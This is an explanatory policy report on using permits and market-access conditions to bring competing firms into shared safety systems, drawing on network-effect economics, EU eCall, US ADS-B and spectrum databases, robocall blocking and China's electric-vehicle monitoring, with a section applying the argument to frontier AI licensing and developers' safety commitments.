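# Making Permission to Deploy Depend on Shared Safety Infrastructure

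## What does it mean to make market access depend on a shared safety system?

A market-access condition is a requirement that a company must meet before it may sell, use or connect a product, or operate at all. Governments impose such conditions on cars, medicines, aircraft, radios and telephone companies. Most conditions concern only the product itself, such as whether a drug works or a wing is strong enough. A smaller group requires the product or its maker to join a system that competitors also use, such as a common protocol, registry, database or monitoring service. Such a system is shared safety infrastructure if it provides better protection as more companies or products join.

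A shared safety system becomes more valuable to each user as others join, which economists call a network effect. An ordinary product standard doesn't depend on other users in this way. A stronger brake shortens a car's stopping distance whatever brakes other cars have. But a radio that broadcasts an aircraft's position does nothing until someone else receives the signal, and its owner is still exposed to aircraft that don't broadcast. If half the aircraft over a city carry the equipment, only a quarter of chance encounters will involve two equipped aircraft. If 90 percent carry it, the share rises to 81 percent.

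Some real schemes fall between the two. New types of car in the European Union must carry eCall, a device that phones the emergency number 112 after a severe crash and sends data about the car. One driver's eCall works just as well if no other car has it. But it needs mobile networks that carry the data and call centres that can read it, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/758* (2015) pairs the duty on carmakers with a coordinated upgrade of both. The shared part is the call centres, which are hardly worth equipping for a handful of cars.

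### Permission as a legal tool

In legal terms, a market-access condition is usually a term in a permit. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as an agency's permission to do something that a statute otherwise forbids. The agency's power to grant it must come from a statute, the agency must have some discretion, and courts must be able to review its decisions. A certificate, an approval or a registration can also qualify as a permit. So an agency cannot impose a market-access condition without authority from the legislature, and a company it turns away can sue.

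Biber and Ruhl place permits on a spectrum from general to specific. At the general end, the agency permits a whole class of activity, and anyone who fits the class may go ahead unless the agency withdraws the permit. At the specific end, the activity is forbidden until the agency has reviewed and approved an individual applicant's case. Specific permits let the agency tailor its terms, which is worthwhile when the possible harm is large. They also add fixed costs for forms, lawyers and data gathering, which burden small firms most and favour companies that have been through the process before.

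Shared infrastructure tends to require general rules rather than case-by-case decisions, at least for the shared part. A common protocol must be the same for every applicant, so the regulator has to set it once for everybody. The regulator then examines each product only to see whether it follows the protocol.

### Protocol, register, operator, refusal

A working scheme has a common technical protocol, a register of participants, an operator that runs or monitors the system, and a point at which someone can refuse or withdraw permission to deploy.

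Engineers usually write the protocol, and the regulator then gives it legal force. Aircraft in much of US airspace must carry ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), which transmits their position and velocity. The detailed standards come from RTCA, a standards body with members from industry, government and academia, according to *Inclusion of Additional Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Technical Standard Orders* (2023) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA writes particular versions of those standards into its rules. When it accepted newer versions in 2023, it kept the old ones valid, so nobody had to replace working equipment.

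The register ties a device or a message to someone the regulator can find. An aircraft receives a unique address at registration, and its ADS-B equipment transmits that address. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists wrong addresses as one reason for prohibiting most portable transmitters. Pilots had to enter the address by hand for each aircraft they flew, and many entered it wrongly. Aircraft then dropped out of controllers' systems or set off traffic conflict alerts. For eCall, by contrast, European lawmakers prohibited constant tracking of the car, and the closest equivalent to a register is the record of approved vehicle types.

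The operators of these shared systems vary more. The FAA itself monitors whether aircraft broadcast correctly. In the 3.5 GHz radio band, where newer users share frequencies with government radar, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) designates administrators to run the databases that assign frequencies. Under federal regulations, each administrator serves a five-year term, which the FCC may renew, and may charge a reasonable fee, which the FCC may review. Administrators must also give each other the data they need to coordinate, since two databases without records of each other's devices could assign clashing frequencies.

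### Where permission can fail

Authorities can refuse market access before a product goes on sale. Type approval officially certifies that a product design meets the rules, and no unit of that design may be sold without it. Under the eCall regulation, from 31 March 2018 national authorities could approve a new type of car only if its eCall system complied. No maker can bypass such a requirement, but it takes effect slowly. Retrofitting was voluntary for types that already had approval, so older designs could stay on the road without the device. The American counterpart for transmitters is equipment authorization, which the FCC requires before anyone may market a radio device.

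Another option is to restrict where a product can operate without restricting its sale. Since January 2020, the ADS-B requirement has applied in designated airspace, mainly at high altitude and around busy airports. It covers both old and new aircraft. Owners who never fly there don't have to buy the equipment, and the eCFR text allows operators of unequipped aircraft to ask air traffic control for an exception at least an hour before the flight.

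A live check makes permission expire unless the device keeps renewing it. Under the 6 GHz rules in the eCFR, a standard-power wireless access point must register with a frequency coordination system before it first transmits, then contact that system at least once a day for a fresh list of permitted frequencies. If it misses a day, it may keep transmitting until 11:59 p.m. the following day and then must stop. The 3.5 GHz rules require a faster response, giving a device 60 seconds after an instruction to stop transmitting, change frequency or cut its power. In effect, software issues each device a permit specific to its location, without the months of paperwork that make such permits expensive.

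In the remaining method, competitors disconnect a company on the regulator's order. US phone companies must file details of their business and their measures against illegal automated calls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC wrote in 2026 that carriers further along a call's route may accept calls only from providers whose filings appear in the database and have not been removed by enforcement action. In *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026), the FCC removed 14 companies on 2 September. TCPAWorld's *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers* (2026) reported that other carriers had two days to begin blocking their calls. The FCC did not need to touch the 14 companies' equipment, because a phone company has little left to sell if no other carrier will accept its calls.

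A related telephone system, STIR/SHAKEN, lets carriers check that caller ID information is genuine. The company where the call starts adds a signed statement, called an attestation, vouching for the caller's right to use the number. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2023) describes both the technical process of authentication and the governance of the certificates that make the signatures trustworthy. The duty to take measures against robocalls also covers providers that have not yet adopted STIR/SHAKEN because they lack the necessary equipment.

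Regulators can combine these methods. A maker of 3.5 GHz radios must first get equipment authorization. When one of its devices later tries to connect, the database must check the device's identification number against the FCC's list and deny service if the device is uncertified. Radios sold without authorization would therefore get no service from any database. The table shows how the parts fit together in each case.

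| Case | Common protocol | Register | Operator | Point of refusal and sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCall in EU cars | European standards for the emergency call and its data | Approved vehicle types | Emergency call centres, reached over public mobile networks | Before sale: no approval for a new type without a compliant system |
| ADS-B Out in US aircraft | Broadcast standards for 1090 MHz and 978 MHz | Aircraft addresses | FAA | In a place: possible denial of designated airspace |
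| US 3.5 GHz band | Secure exchange between device and frequency database | Devices, with location, antenna height and serial number | Administrators designated by the FCC | Before sale and live: no service for uncertified devices; shutdown within 60 seconds on instruction |
| US 6 GHz standard-power access points | Daily retrieval of permitted frequencies | Access points, with location, antenna height and serial number | Coordination-system operators designated by the FCC | Live: end of transmission once contact lapses |
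| US telephone calls | STIR/SHAKEN caller ID authentication | Robocall Mitigation Database | FCC for the database; separate governance for certificates | Disconnection: other carriers must refuse the provider's calls |

### What the instrument is not

Governments have other ways to get companies into a common system, but all of them let a company that refuses to join stay on the market. A voluntary commitment binds only the companies that make it. The European Union tried voluntary commitments for eCall after 2003 and concluded in the 2015 regulation that progress had been insufficient. Voluntary participation can still exist alongside a mandate. For example, the FAA has a separate equipment standard for gliders and balloons that are exempt from carrying ADS-B but whose owners want to be seen.

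A subsidy lowers the price of joining, but a company can decline it. Procurement rules make participation a condition of selling to the government, so they strongly affect firms that depend on public contracts but have little effect on those that sell to consumers. Liability makes a company pay for harm. Smith (2024) points out in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that liability, unlike licensing, applies only after the harm has occurred. Liability also suits shared systems poorly because it would be hard to prove in court that one company's failure to participate caused a particular accident.

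Fines are more similar to refusing approval, and regulators often use the two together. The eCall regulation requires penalties for false declarations and falsified test results, because an approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. But a company can treat a fine as a cost of business and keep selling, which it can't legally do without a required approval.

### The terms for artificial intelligence

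A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the term more narrowly as a highly capable model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for regulation and suggested first identifying candidates by the amount of computing used to train them, a measure for which laws often set a threshold.

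The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and deployment means putting the model into use. Smith separates deployment from two earlier stages, assembling the computing hardware and training the model, and points out that a government could require a licence at any of the three. A deployment licence could also include conditions on how the developer trained the model, but it would come too late if thieves copied the model during training.

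A developer can deploy a model in two main ways. It can host the model and let customers reach it through a chatbot or a programming interface, so that every request passes through machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can run or change the model on their own hardware. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) observes that many widely adopted releases do not meet the conditions that "open source" normally implies. The difference between hosted and open-weight models matters for a market-access condition because a regulator can order a company to cut off access to a hosted model, but copies of the weights that people have already downloaded run without any connection to the company.

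Provenance data records where content came from and whether AI made it, and can be attached to the content or hidden in it. A watermark is the hidden kind, a signal in generated content that software can later detect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes such embedded patterns among the techniques for tracing outputs back to a model, and lists their standardisation as a topic for further research. Watermarks show the network effect clearly, since one that only its maker's software can read is of little use to a newspaper checking a photograph of unknown origin.

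A licence that serves as a condition of market access comes from a government, but the word has other meanings. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses "per-deployment licensing" for a cloud platform's control over which customers may use a model, which is a company's decision about its own service. The Llama 3.1 Community License, under which Meta released a family of open-weight models, is a software licence that requires very large platforms to obtain separate permission.

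Under the simplest existing proposals for government permission, a developer could qualify without any other company taking part. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses "approval regulation", in which the state clears a product for development, production and marketing, and takes the FAA's certification of aircraft designs as one template. The "release gate" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let regulators decide on deployment after independent tests of the model. Shared safety infrastructure would add a duty to connect to a common system, such as a monitoring service that receives reports from every licensed developer or a provenance protocol that all of them use.

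## Why would competitors not adopt a shared safety system unless required to?

A company that joins a shared safety system pays the full cost of joining, but much of the benefit goes to other members and the public. Its own benefit depends on how many competitors join, which it can't know in advance. Economists worked out the consequences in the 1980s, mostly by studying telephones, computers and video equipment.

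### Waiting for the others

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied how network effects shape competition between firms. These effects can be direct, as with a telephone, or indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software. In their model, a customer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that customer on its own and v(y) is the extra value of a network that the customer expects to reach size y. Customers must decide before they know the network's actual size, and their expectations can be self-fulfilling, because if everyone expects one firm to dominate, everyone will pay more for its product and it will dominate.

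Katz and Shapiro then asked whether firms would choose to make their products compatible. Firms acting jointly adopt a common standard only if it raises their total profit by more than it costs. But customers gain too, so the benefit to society is larger than the rise in profit. When the cost falls between those two amounts, the firms reject a standard that would benefit society overall, even if the winners among them can compensate the losers. Without compensation, any firm that expects to lose can refuse. The largest firm often expects to lose, because compatibility lets smaller rivals offer their customers the same big network. Katz and Shapiro showed that sharing the costs makes agreement more likely, but they declined to draw policy conclusions from such a simple model.

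Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) examines how firms decide whether to leave an old standard for a better one. If the firms have the same preferences and know it, they all switch. If they don't know how keen the others are, they may not. A very keen firm will go first, but a moderately keen one will switch only after another firm has. If all of them are moderately keen, nobody starts, although all would gain by moving together. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Communication between the firms can remove it when they want the same thing, but can make it worse when they don't.

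For example, AM stereo spread slowly in the United States after the FCC declined in 1982 to choose among several competing systems. The systems were about equally good, so none had an obvious lead, and stations avoided agreeing on one partly because they feared antitrust law.

### A worked example with ten firms

Suppose ten firms can each pay 6 a year to belong to a shared safety system. Each member gains an amount b for every other member, so a firm with n fellow members comes out ahead if b × n is more than 6.

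If b is 1, a firm joins only when at least seven others do. When nobody belongs, the first firm to join would lose 6, so nobody joins. When all ten belong, each gains 9 and gives up 6, so nobody leaves. Both situations are stable, so a mandate only has to move the industry from the first to the second. It doesn't have to cover every firm, because once a rule has brought in seven, the remaining three will join by choice. The regulator could then repeal the rule without losing a member.

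If b is 0.5, a firm gains only 4.5 a year even when all nine competitors belong, which is less than its cost of 6. No firm joins voluntarily, and better communication won't change that. The system may still be worthwhile if it also protects people outside the industry. Ten firms make 45 pairs, so if each pair of members gives the public a benefit of 1, the public gains 45 and the firms together gain 45, against a total cost of 60. But each firm would be 1.5 a year better off outside, so the regulator must enforce the rule permanently. If inspections cost more than 30 a year, the scheme is no longer worthwhile.

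If the public benefit were only 0.2 per pair, the total benefit would be 54 and the cost would still be 60, so the mandate would produce a net loss of 6 a year.

| If all ten firms join | b = 1, no public benefit | b = 0.5, public benefit 1 per pair | b = 0.5, public benefit 0.2 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's gain after paying 6 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Benefit to the firms together | 90 | 45 | 45 |
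| Benefit to the public | 0 | 45 | 9 |
| Total cost | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Net value | 30 | 30 | −6 |

A mandate can therefore help firms that are waiting for one another, or make firms pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. It does harm when its cost exceeds the combined private and public benefits. When b is 0.5, each firm loses 1.5 whether the public gains 45 or 9, so the firms have the same reason to object in either case. A regulator can't tell from their objections whether the rule is worthwhile. It has to estimate the public benefit, which in this example must exceed a third of a unit per pair for the rule to be worthwhile.

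Every firm in the example has the same costs and benefits, but real mandates rarely spread them equally, as aircraft owners found when they had to buy broadcasting equipment.

### Arguments against a mandate

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that economists diagnose market failure in networks too often. Some supposed externalities are only changes in price, which move money between buyers and sellers without waste. Ownership and contracts can resolve many others. With b at 1, for example, the operator of the safety system could promise to refund any firm that joined if fewer than seven others did. Joining would then carry no risk, so all ten firms would join and the operator would never pay a refund. Such guarantees seem to be rare, and firms might doubt that a new operator could afford to honour one. A guarantee also wouldn't work when b is 0.5, because the firms would lose money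 even if all ten joined. The public would have to pay them to join, and millions of people can't easily negotiate a contract with ten companies.

A regulator may also choose the wrong standard. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) consider government involvement fairly uncontroversial when the gains from coordination are large and there is little left to invent, as with daylight-saving time and driving on the right. They warn that in highly technical fields, the government may lack expertise, the industry may capture the regulator, and everyone may get stuck with the standard the government chose. The FCC chose the wrong standard for colour television. In 1950 it approved a system that was incompatible with existing black-and-white sets, and in 1953 it replaced that system with a compatible one. Few people had bought colour sets by then, so the mistake was much easier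 to correct than it would have been once every household had one.

A regulator can reduce this risk by standardising less. Farrell and Simcoe describe industry bodies that agree on only part of an interface and leave the rest to each company. This partial agreement makes it cheaper to build converters later. A safety mandate could likewise specify the format of a report without prescribing the software that produces it.

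Large companies may also have selfish reasons to want a mandate. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. A costly requirement benefits the dominant firm if it raises the price that firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. This works even if the small firms stay in business, because higher costs make them produce less. The dominant firm also doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman observe that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

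A fixed fee raises unit costs more for small firms than for large ones. A fee of 6 adds 0.1 per unit for a firm that sells 60 units, but 1 per unit for a firm that sells 6. Small firms may leave the market, and new ones may never enter.

This is consistent with Katz and Shapiro's finding that large firms resist compatibility, because a large firm has reason to fight a rule that opens its network to rivals but to welcome one that mainly adds fixed costs. A large firm's support is therefore weak evidence that a safety mandate is a good idea. A regulator could reduce large firms' advantage by charging fees in proportion to sales, but small firms would still need staff for compliance.

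### Subsidies, liability, procurement and consortia

A subsidy can start a system that would then sustain itself. With b at 1, the government could pay the first firm 6, the second 5 and so on down to 1 for the sixth. The seventh would break even, and the rest would join for their own benefit. These one-time payments would total 21. With b at 0.5, the government would have to pay each firm at least 1.5 every year to keep it in. That is worth paying if the public gains 45, but not if it gains 9. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of the 2009 US stimulus package, which offered doctors incentives to adopt standardised electronic medical records but did not pick a technology. Subsidies spare small firms the cost that a mandate would impose, but taxpayers bear it instead.

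Liability works better for keeping a system together than for starting one. Suppose b is 0.5, the public benefit is 1 per pair, and courts charge each firm for the harm its absence causes. If the other nine firms belong, a firm that stays out deprives the public of 9, and charging it even a fraction of that would be enough to make it join. But if no other firm belongs, a firm that joins forms no pairs and prevents no harm, so courts would have nothing to charge it for if it stayed out.

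Liability can also work alongside a mandate. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that complying with a federal AI regime should not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. Otherwise a company might meet the regime's requirements and ignore dangers they don't cover.

A single large buyer can sometimes get enough firms to join. Farrell and Simcoe say Walmart played an important part in standardising radio tags for goods by committing to one specification. A government that bought from seven of the ten firms could also get enough firms to join when b is 1. When b is 0.5, each firm would weigh its annual loss of 1.5 against the profit from government contracts.

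Industry consortia are the obvious choice when firms only need to agree. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares negotiation in a committee with a race in which one firm commits and the others follow. The committee reaches a common standard more often but takes longer. Consortia also tend to compare the technical merits of the options carefully. But most cannot enforce their standards, according to Farrell and Simcoe, and a company can look for the consortium most favorable to it. A consortium could get all ten firms to join when b is 1, but it could not keep them when b is 0.5, because each would save money by leaving.

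### How well the argument fits AI

How much a developer gains from joining probably depends on the type of safety system. If developers shared reports of attackers, each might gain directly, since a group banned by one company may try the next. A common watermark mostly helps newspapers, social networks and their readers, so the developer that adds it may gain little. Monitoring for rare catastrophes could bring a developer no private gain, because nearly all the benefit would go to the public. The developer would still pay for the staff and computing, and might lose customers who dislike being watched.

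With b at zero in the ten-firm example, the public benefit would have to exceed 1.33 per pair to justify the cost of 60. The reason for a mandate would then be that companies don't bear the harm they cause to others, as with pollution, rather than network effects among developers. That reason alone doesn't justify a shared system, because a regulator could require each developer to monitor its own model. The case for sharing depends on whether combined information reveals more than separate information. It might, for example, if someone divided a dangerous project among several companies' models so that no single developer saw the whole.

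Counting pairs may also overstate the value of partial membership. If nine of ten firms belong, they form 36 of the 45 possible pairs, or 80 percent. But if people who want to misuse AI can easily move to the tenth firm, the public may get much less than 80 percent of the protection. Seven members are enough for the system to cover its costs, but they may provide little security against someone who seeks out a nonmember.

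Some developers and their critics already describe AI safety as a coordination problem. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February, describing the policy as a "voluntary framework". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's main justification for the new version was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related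 to competitors. ARI writes that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this.

One reply is that the companies knew about their competitors when they made the promises. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued over whether such commitments were ever meant to bind a company acting alone. One side pointed to earlier writing about escape clauses and about the expectation that the commitments would work by influencing government policy. A commenter answered that a promise to delay if necessary would be strange if it had an unstated exception for when rivals did not delay. On that reading, competition explains why the promise was hard to keep, but the company still chose to drop it.

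The ten-firm example also suggests that "coordination problem" may be too hopeful a name. If b were 1 and enough developers had joined, none would gain by leaving. All three leaders retreated, which looks more like the case where b is 0.5 and a developer always gains by leaving. This evidence is inconclusive, because each company wrote its own policy and there was no common system to join. Perhaps too few developers had made commitments for any of them to benefit.

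Competition also affects the cost, which the example fixes at 6. A developer that delays a model alone loses customers to its rivals, while developers that all delay together lose far fewer. They might all prefer a binding rule to no rule, and each might still break it if it could do so unnoticed. That would explain why developers ask for legislation while weakening their own policies. A less generous explanation, based on Salop and Scheffman's theory, is that the leaders want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. ARI reports that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal law, and that no proposal on offer would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

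## How has vehicle approval put common safety and monitoring equipment into every car?

The European Union used vehicle approval to bring competing carmakers into eCall, and China used its market entry rules to bring them into a system that reports the position and battery condition of electric cars. Both systems connect each car to a public body over mobile networks. eCall sends data only when someone needs help, whereas electric cars in China report at least every 30 seconds while in use.

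### How a car gets approved

A carmaker seeking EU approval submits a file describing the design to the approval authority of a member state of its choice. A test laboratory designated by the authority, called a technical service, tests sample vehicles and parts or watches the carmaker test them. The authority also checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the samples, and then issues a type-approval certificate. With every car, the carmaker supplies a certificate of conformity, declaring that the car matches the approved type. Other member states must register any new car with a valid certificate of conformity, so the carmaker needs only one approval to sell throughout the EU.

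Recognition extends beyond the EU. The UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2025) explains that a 1958 United Nations agreement requires member countries to accept vehicles and parts approved under any UN regulation they have signed up to. They must do so even if another country issued the approval and their own law doesn't yet require it.

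An authority can withdraw an approval if the cars leaving the factory differ from the approved type, and other countries can restrict sales of a car they consider dangerous. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per car.

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and may then sell them without waiting for approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency buys and tests some cars, and it can order a recall. It could require shared equipment by writing a new safety standard, but it would find out whether the equipment worked only after customers had the cars, while a European authority can check before the cars are sold.

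### From the crash to the call centre

Sensors in the car trigger eCall, or occupants can press an SOS button. The car adds an electronic flag to its 112 call so that the mobile network can recognise it as an eCall and route it to the right emergency centre. The car then sends a short message, called the minimum set of data, with the time, its location and direction of travel, and a description of the car. A voice line also opens, but the dispatcher knows where to send help even if nobody in the car can speak.

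Some carmakers run their own emergency call centres. The European Union's 2015 regulation allows owners to use these services, but the car must also have the public system, which must take over if the private one fails. The car must also warn its occupants of any fault that would prevent an emergency call.

The regulation took longer than planned. According to the European Emergency Number Association's *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025), the Commission proposed in 2013 to make eCall compulsory in new types of car from October 2015. Parliament and the member states took almost two years to agree. They strengthened the data protection rules and moved the start to 31 March 2018. Member states had to equip their emergency centres for eCall by 1 October 2017.

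De Winkel (2025) concluded in *Mogelijk gevolg van uitfasering 2G/3G-netwerken voor de effectiviteit van eCall*, a study for the Dutch government, that carmakers could keep selling older designs without eCall until 31 March 2025. Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland* that only 12.5 percent of the cars and vans on Finland's roads had eCall in 2025.

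The same approval includes privacy rules. The device may remember only the car's last three locations, which show its direction of travel, and must continuously delete older ones. Nobody outside the car may obtain those locations before a call. After a call, emergency centres may use the data only to handle the emergency and must then delete it. The device can't exchange personal data with the maker's commercial services. A carmaker that breaks these rules faces penalties. EENA writes that eCall raised privacy concerns at first but no longer does.

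### How many lives eCall saves

The Commission has estimated that eCall could speed up emergency response by 40 percent in towns and 50 percent in the countryside, and reduce road deaths by 4 percent. Supporters have also cited improvements of 40 to 60 percent in response times. De Winkel traced that range to STORM, an early 1990s project that estimated the improvement rather than measured it. The Dutch study couldn't measure it either, because several agencies hold the necessary records and delete them quickly for privacy reasons. De Winkel estimated from investigations of fatal crashes that eCall could prevent about 2.3 percent of road deaths if every car had it.

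The Finnish researchers, Mesimäki and colleagues, came closer to measuring eCall's effect. They estimated that cars had automatically reported 751 crashes between 2019 and 2023. For a sample of crashes, they compared the time of the automatic call with that of the first ordinary call, and treated the gap as the time eCall had saved. In 92 percent of the sampled crashes with injuries or deaths, the gap was less than five minutes, presumably because bystanders or occupants usually have phones too.

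That left about three seriously injured people for whom eCall had probably saved at least five minutes. The researchers calculated that 36 percent of them survived because of eCall, since 36 percent of people killed on Finnish roads don't die immediately. This gave an estimate of one life saved in five years. The 36 percent figure is weak support for that estimate, because some people who die later would die even with faster help, and many badly injured people would survive without it. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency that commissioned the study, acknowledged that it had not identified any crash in which eCall prevented a death. Counting calls through carmakers' own centres could raise the estimate to 1.8 lives at most.

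The small number partly reflects how few cars had eCall. Mesimäki and colleagues expect eCall to prevent about ten deaths in Finland from 2019 to 2035, mostly in rare crashes that nobody would otherwise report for some time, typically when a car leaves a quiet road at night.

Even a small effect may justify a cheap device. In 2013 the Commission expected eCall to cost less than €100 per new car, or roughly €1 billion a year across the EU. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year. If the Dutch estimate of 2.3 percent held for the whole EU, having eCall in every car would save about 460 lives a year, at a little over €2 million each. If the true effect were 0.5 percent, it would save about 100 lives a year, at about €10 million each. Neither figure includes the cost of call centres or false alarms.

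### False alarms

Most eCalls are false alarms. In 15 countries that gave EENA figures for 2024, emergency centres received 356,746 eCalls, of which 53,682, or 15 percent, concerned real emergencies. In Britain, two thirds of eCalls that year were false alarms (RAC Foundation, *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms*, 2025). In Finland, 94 percent of manual calls and 55 percent of automatic ones were unnecessary. Causes include drivers testing the button in a new car, children pressing it, and snow ploughs bumping into parked vehicles.

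A few models produce a disproportionate share of false eCalls. Mesimäki and colleagues found one model that had produced 398 eCalls from 695 cars first used in 2021, and more than nine in ten were false. Nearly all were manual, which suggests that the button is easy to press by mistake, although EU law requires carmakers to design it to avoid accidental presses. A laboratory test can confirm that a button works, but it takes months of everyday use to show how often people press it accidentally.

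Carmakers' own call centres filter out most false alarms. In Finland, only 1.9 percent of the eCalls they passed on were unnecessary, compared with 87.6 percent of those that went straight to the public centres. But Finnish dispatchers said that routing calls through the carmakers caused significant delays, and that they had often heard about the crash from someone else by the time the call reached them. EENA warns that public centres face the same trade-off between filtering and speed. If they wait for confirmation before sending help, they lose the advantage of an automatic call from a car whose occupants can't speak.

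The dispatchers interviewed in Finland didn't yet see false alarms as a problem, though some worried about the growing number. EU emergency centres received 421,000 eCalls in 2021 and 658,000 in 2023. When a dispatcher can't tell whether a call is real, rescue crews usually drive out, and driving at speed can cause a crash.

### The end of 2G and 3G

The first generation of eCall works only on 2G and 3G mobile networks, which phone companies are closing to make way for newer ones. EU law required carmakers to fit the device but didn't require phone companies to keep those networks running for as long as the cars are in use.

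The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1180* (2024) moves eCall to 4G and 5G. Since 1 January 2026, authorities have had to refuse approval to new types of car without the new version. From 1 January 2027, certificates of conformity for new cars with the old version become invalid, so owners can't register those cars. Covering every new car spreads the equipment much faster than the method lawmakers chose for 2018, which covered only new designs.

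The 2G and 3G eCall devices in cars already on the road can't switch to newer networks, which require different hardware and software. The European Commission's *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down* (2026) reports an estimate that 64 million vehicles could lose eCall, with no add-on devices expected before 2030. It also reports the study's recommendation that the Commission urge every member state to keep at least one older network until then.

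Countries plan to close their 2G networks at different times, so a car that relies on 2G for emergency calls can lose that service by crossing a border. In the Netherlands, one operator planned to close its 2G network at the end of 2026 and another in 2027. Finnish operators may run 2G until the end of 2029. In Germany, Telekom plans to close 2G in June 2028 and Vodafone in September 2028, but Euro Security's *NG eCall* reports that Vodafone will keep it open for eCall and other critical uses until 2030.

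The Commission's 2024 regulation does not estimate what the new equipment will cost. Replacing the old equipment would be expensive. 5GAA's *Position Paper on the eCall Legacy Fleet* (2024) argues that upgrading more than 70 million vehicles in under three years is unworkable. The control unit is deeply integrated into the car, and changing it could require new certification for other systems. This technical difficulty is real, although 5GAA represents carmakers and technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding the cost.

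Closing the networks will probably cause few additional deaths. De Winkel estimated that first-generation eCall prevents about three deaths a year in the Netherlands (range 0.6 to 5.6). Even if the networks stayed open, it would prevent only 2.4 in 2030 and 0.4 in 2040, as owners scrap their older cars. In Finland, the share of cars with a working eCall will fall from about 23 percent to 14 percent when 2G closes, but Mesimäki and colleagues expect it to then rise to 27 percent by 2035.

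The systems that receive emergency calls can also lag behind the equipment in cars. British guidance, *Next Generation eCall in cars and light commercial vehicles* (2026), warns that the new version may not operate before 31 March 2027 and tells drivers to use a mobile phone or a roadside telephone instead.

### Continuous monitoring of electric cars in China

China's monitoring system follows the national standard GB/T 32960. A draft of the standard's first part, the Chinese government's *电动汽车远程服务与管理系统技术规范 第1部分* (2016), describes a system with three levels. A terminal in the car collects data on the vehicle and its main components and sends them to the carmaker's platform. The carmaker passes data to a public platform run by national or local government or a body that government appoints.

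The Chinese government's *电动汽车远程服务与管理系统技术规范 第3部分* (2016), a draft of the standard's part on communication, sets a common format for this exchange. Each car logs in, reports in real time and logs out, and the carmaker's platform must also log in to the public platform. The reports include the car's position, speed, mileage and charging state, its battery's voltage and temperature, and any fault warnings. Under the final 2016 standard, cars report at least every 30 seconds. For the most serious warnings, the public platform also receives second-by-second data from the 30 seconds before and after the warning.

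A revised communication standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specifications for remote service and management system for electric vehicles* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025, and a new version of the first part followed on 1 December. The communication standard provides for a register, which eCall lacks. According to Code of China's *GB/T 32960.3-2025* (2025), a carmaker's platform registers itself and its vehicles with the receiving platform, which can then check that incoming data are genuine.

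The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies may ignore unless another rule makes it binding. China's industry ministry made this one binding. In late 2016 it told carmakers to install terminals in all new electric vehicles from January 2017. Its 2017 rules on market entry then required makers to monitor every electric vehicle they sold and connect their platforms to the government's. Subsidies became a further incentive after some companies claimed public money for vehicles that nobody drove. The government responded by tying payments for many commercial vehicles to distance travelled, which it could check through the platform.

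The Associated Press reported in November 2018 that more than 200 manufacturers, including Tesla, Volkswagen and General Motors, were sending data to government-backed centres. The national centre covered more than 1.1 million vehicles at the time and more than six million by the end of 2021.

The main documented safety use is investigating fires. In August 2019, the national platform reported 79 safety incidents involving 96 vehicles since May. Batteries caused 58 percent of the fires whose cause investigators had found, and collisions caused 19 percent. Such figures help engineers and regulators decide which batteries to examine, and only a system that covers many makers can produce them quickly. They don't show how many fires early warnings prevented.

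The main objection is that the system lets the state track individual drivers. Officials told the Associated Press that they used the data to improve safety, plan charging stations and catch subsidy fraud. A manager at the Shanghai monitoring centre argued that the government had other ways to watch people and didn't need such a platform. The centre held vehicle identification numbers, not owners' names, but it could ask a carmaker for a name and had done so before. The police could look up the owner themselves.

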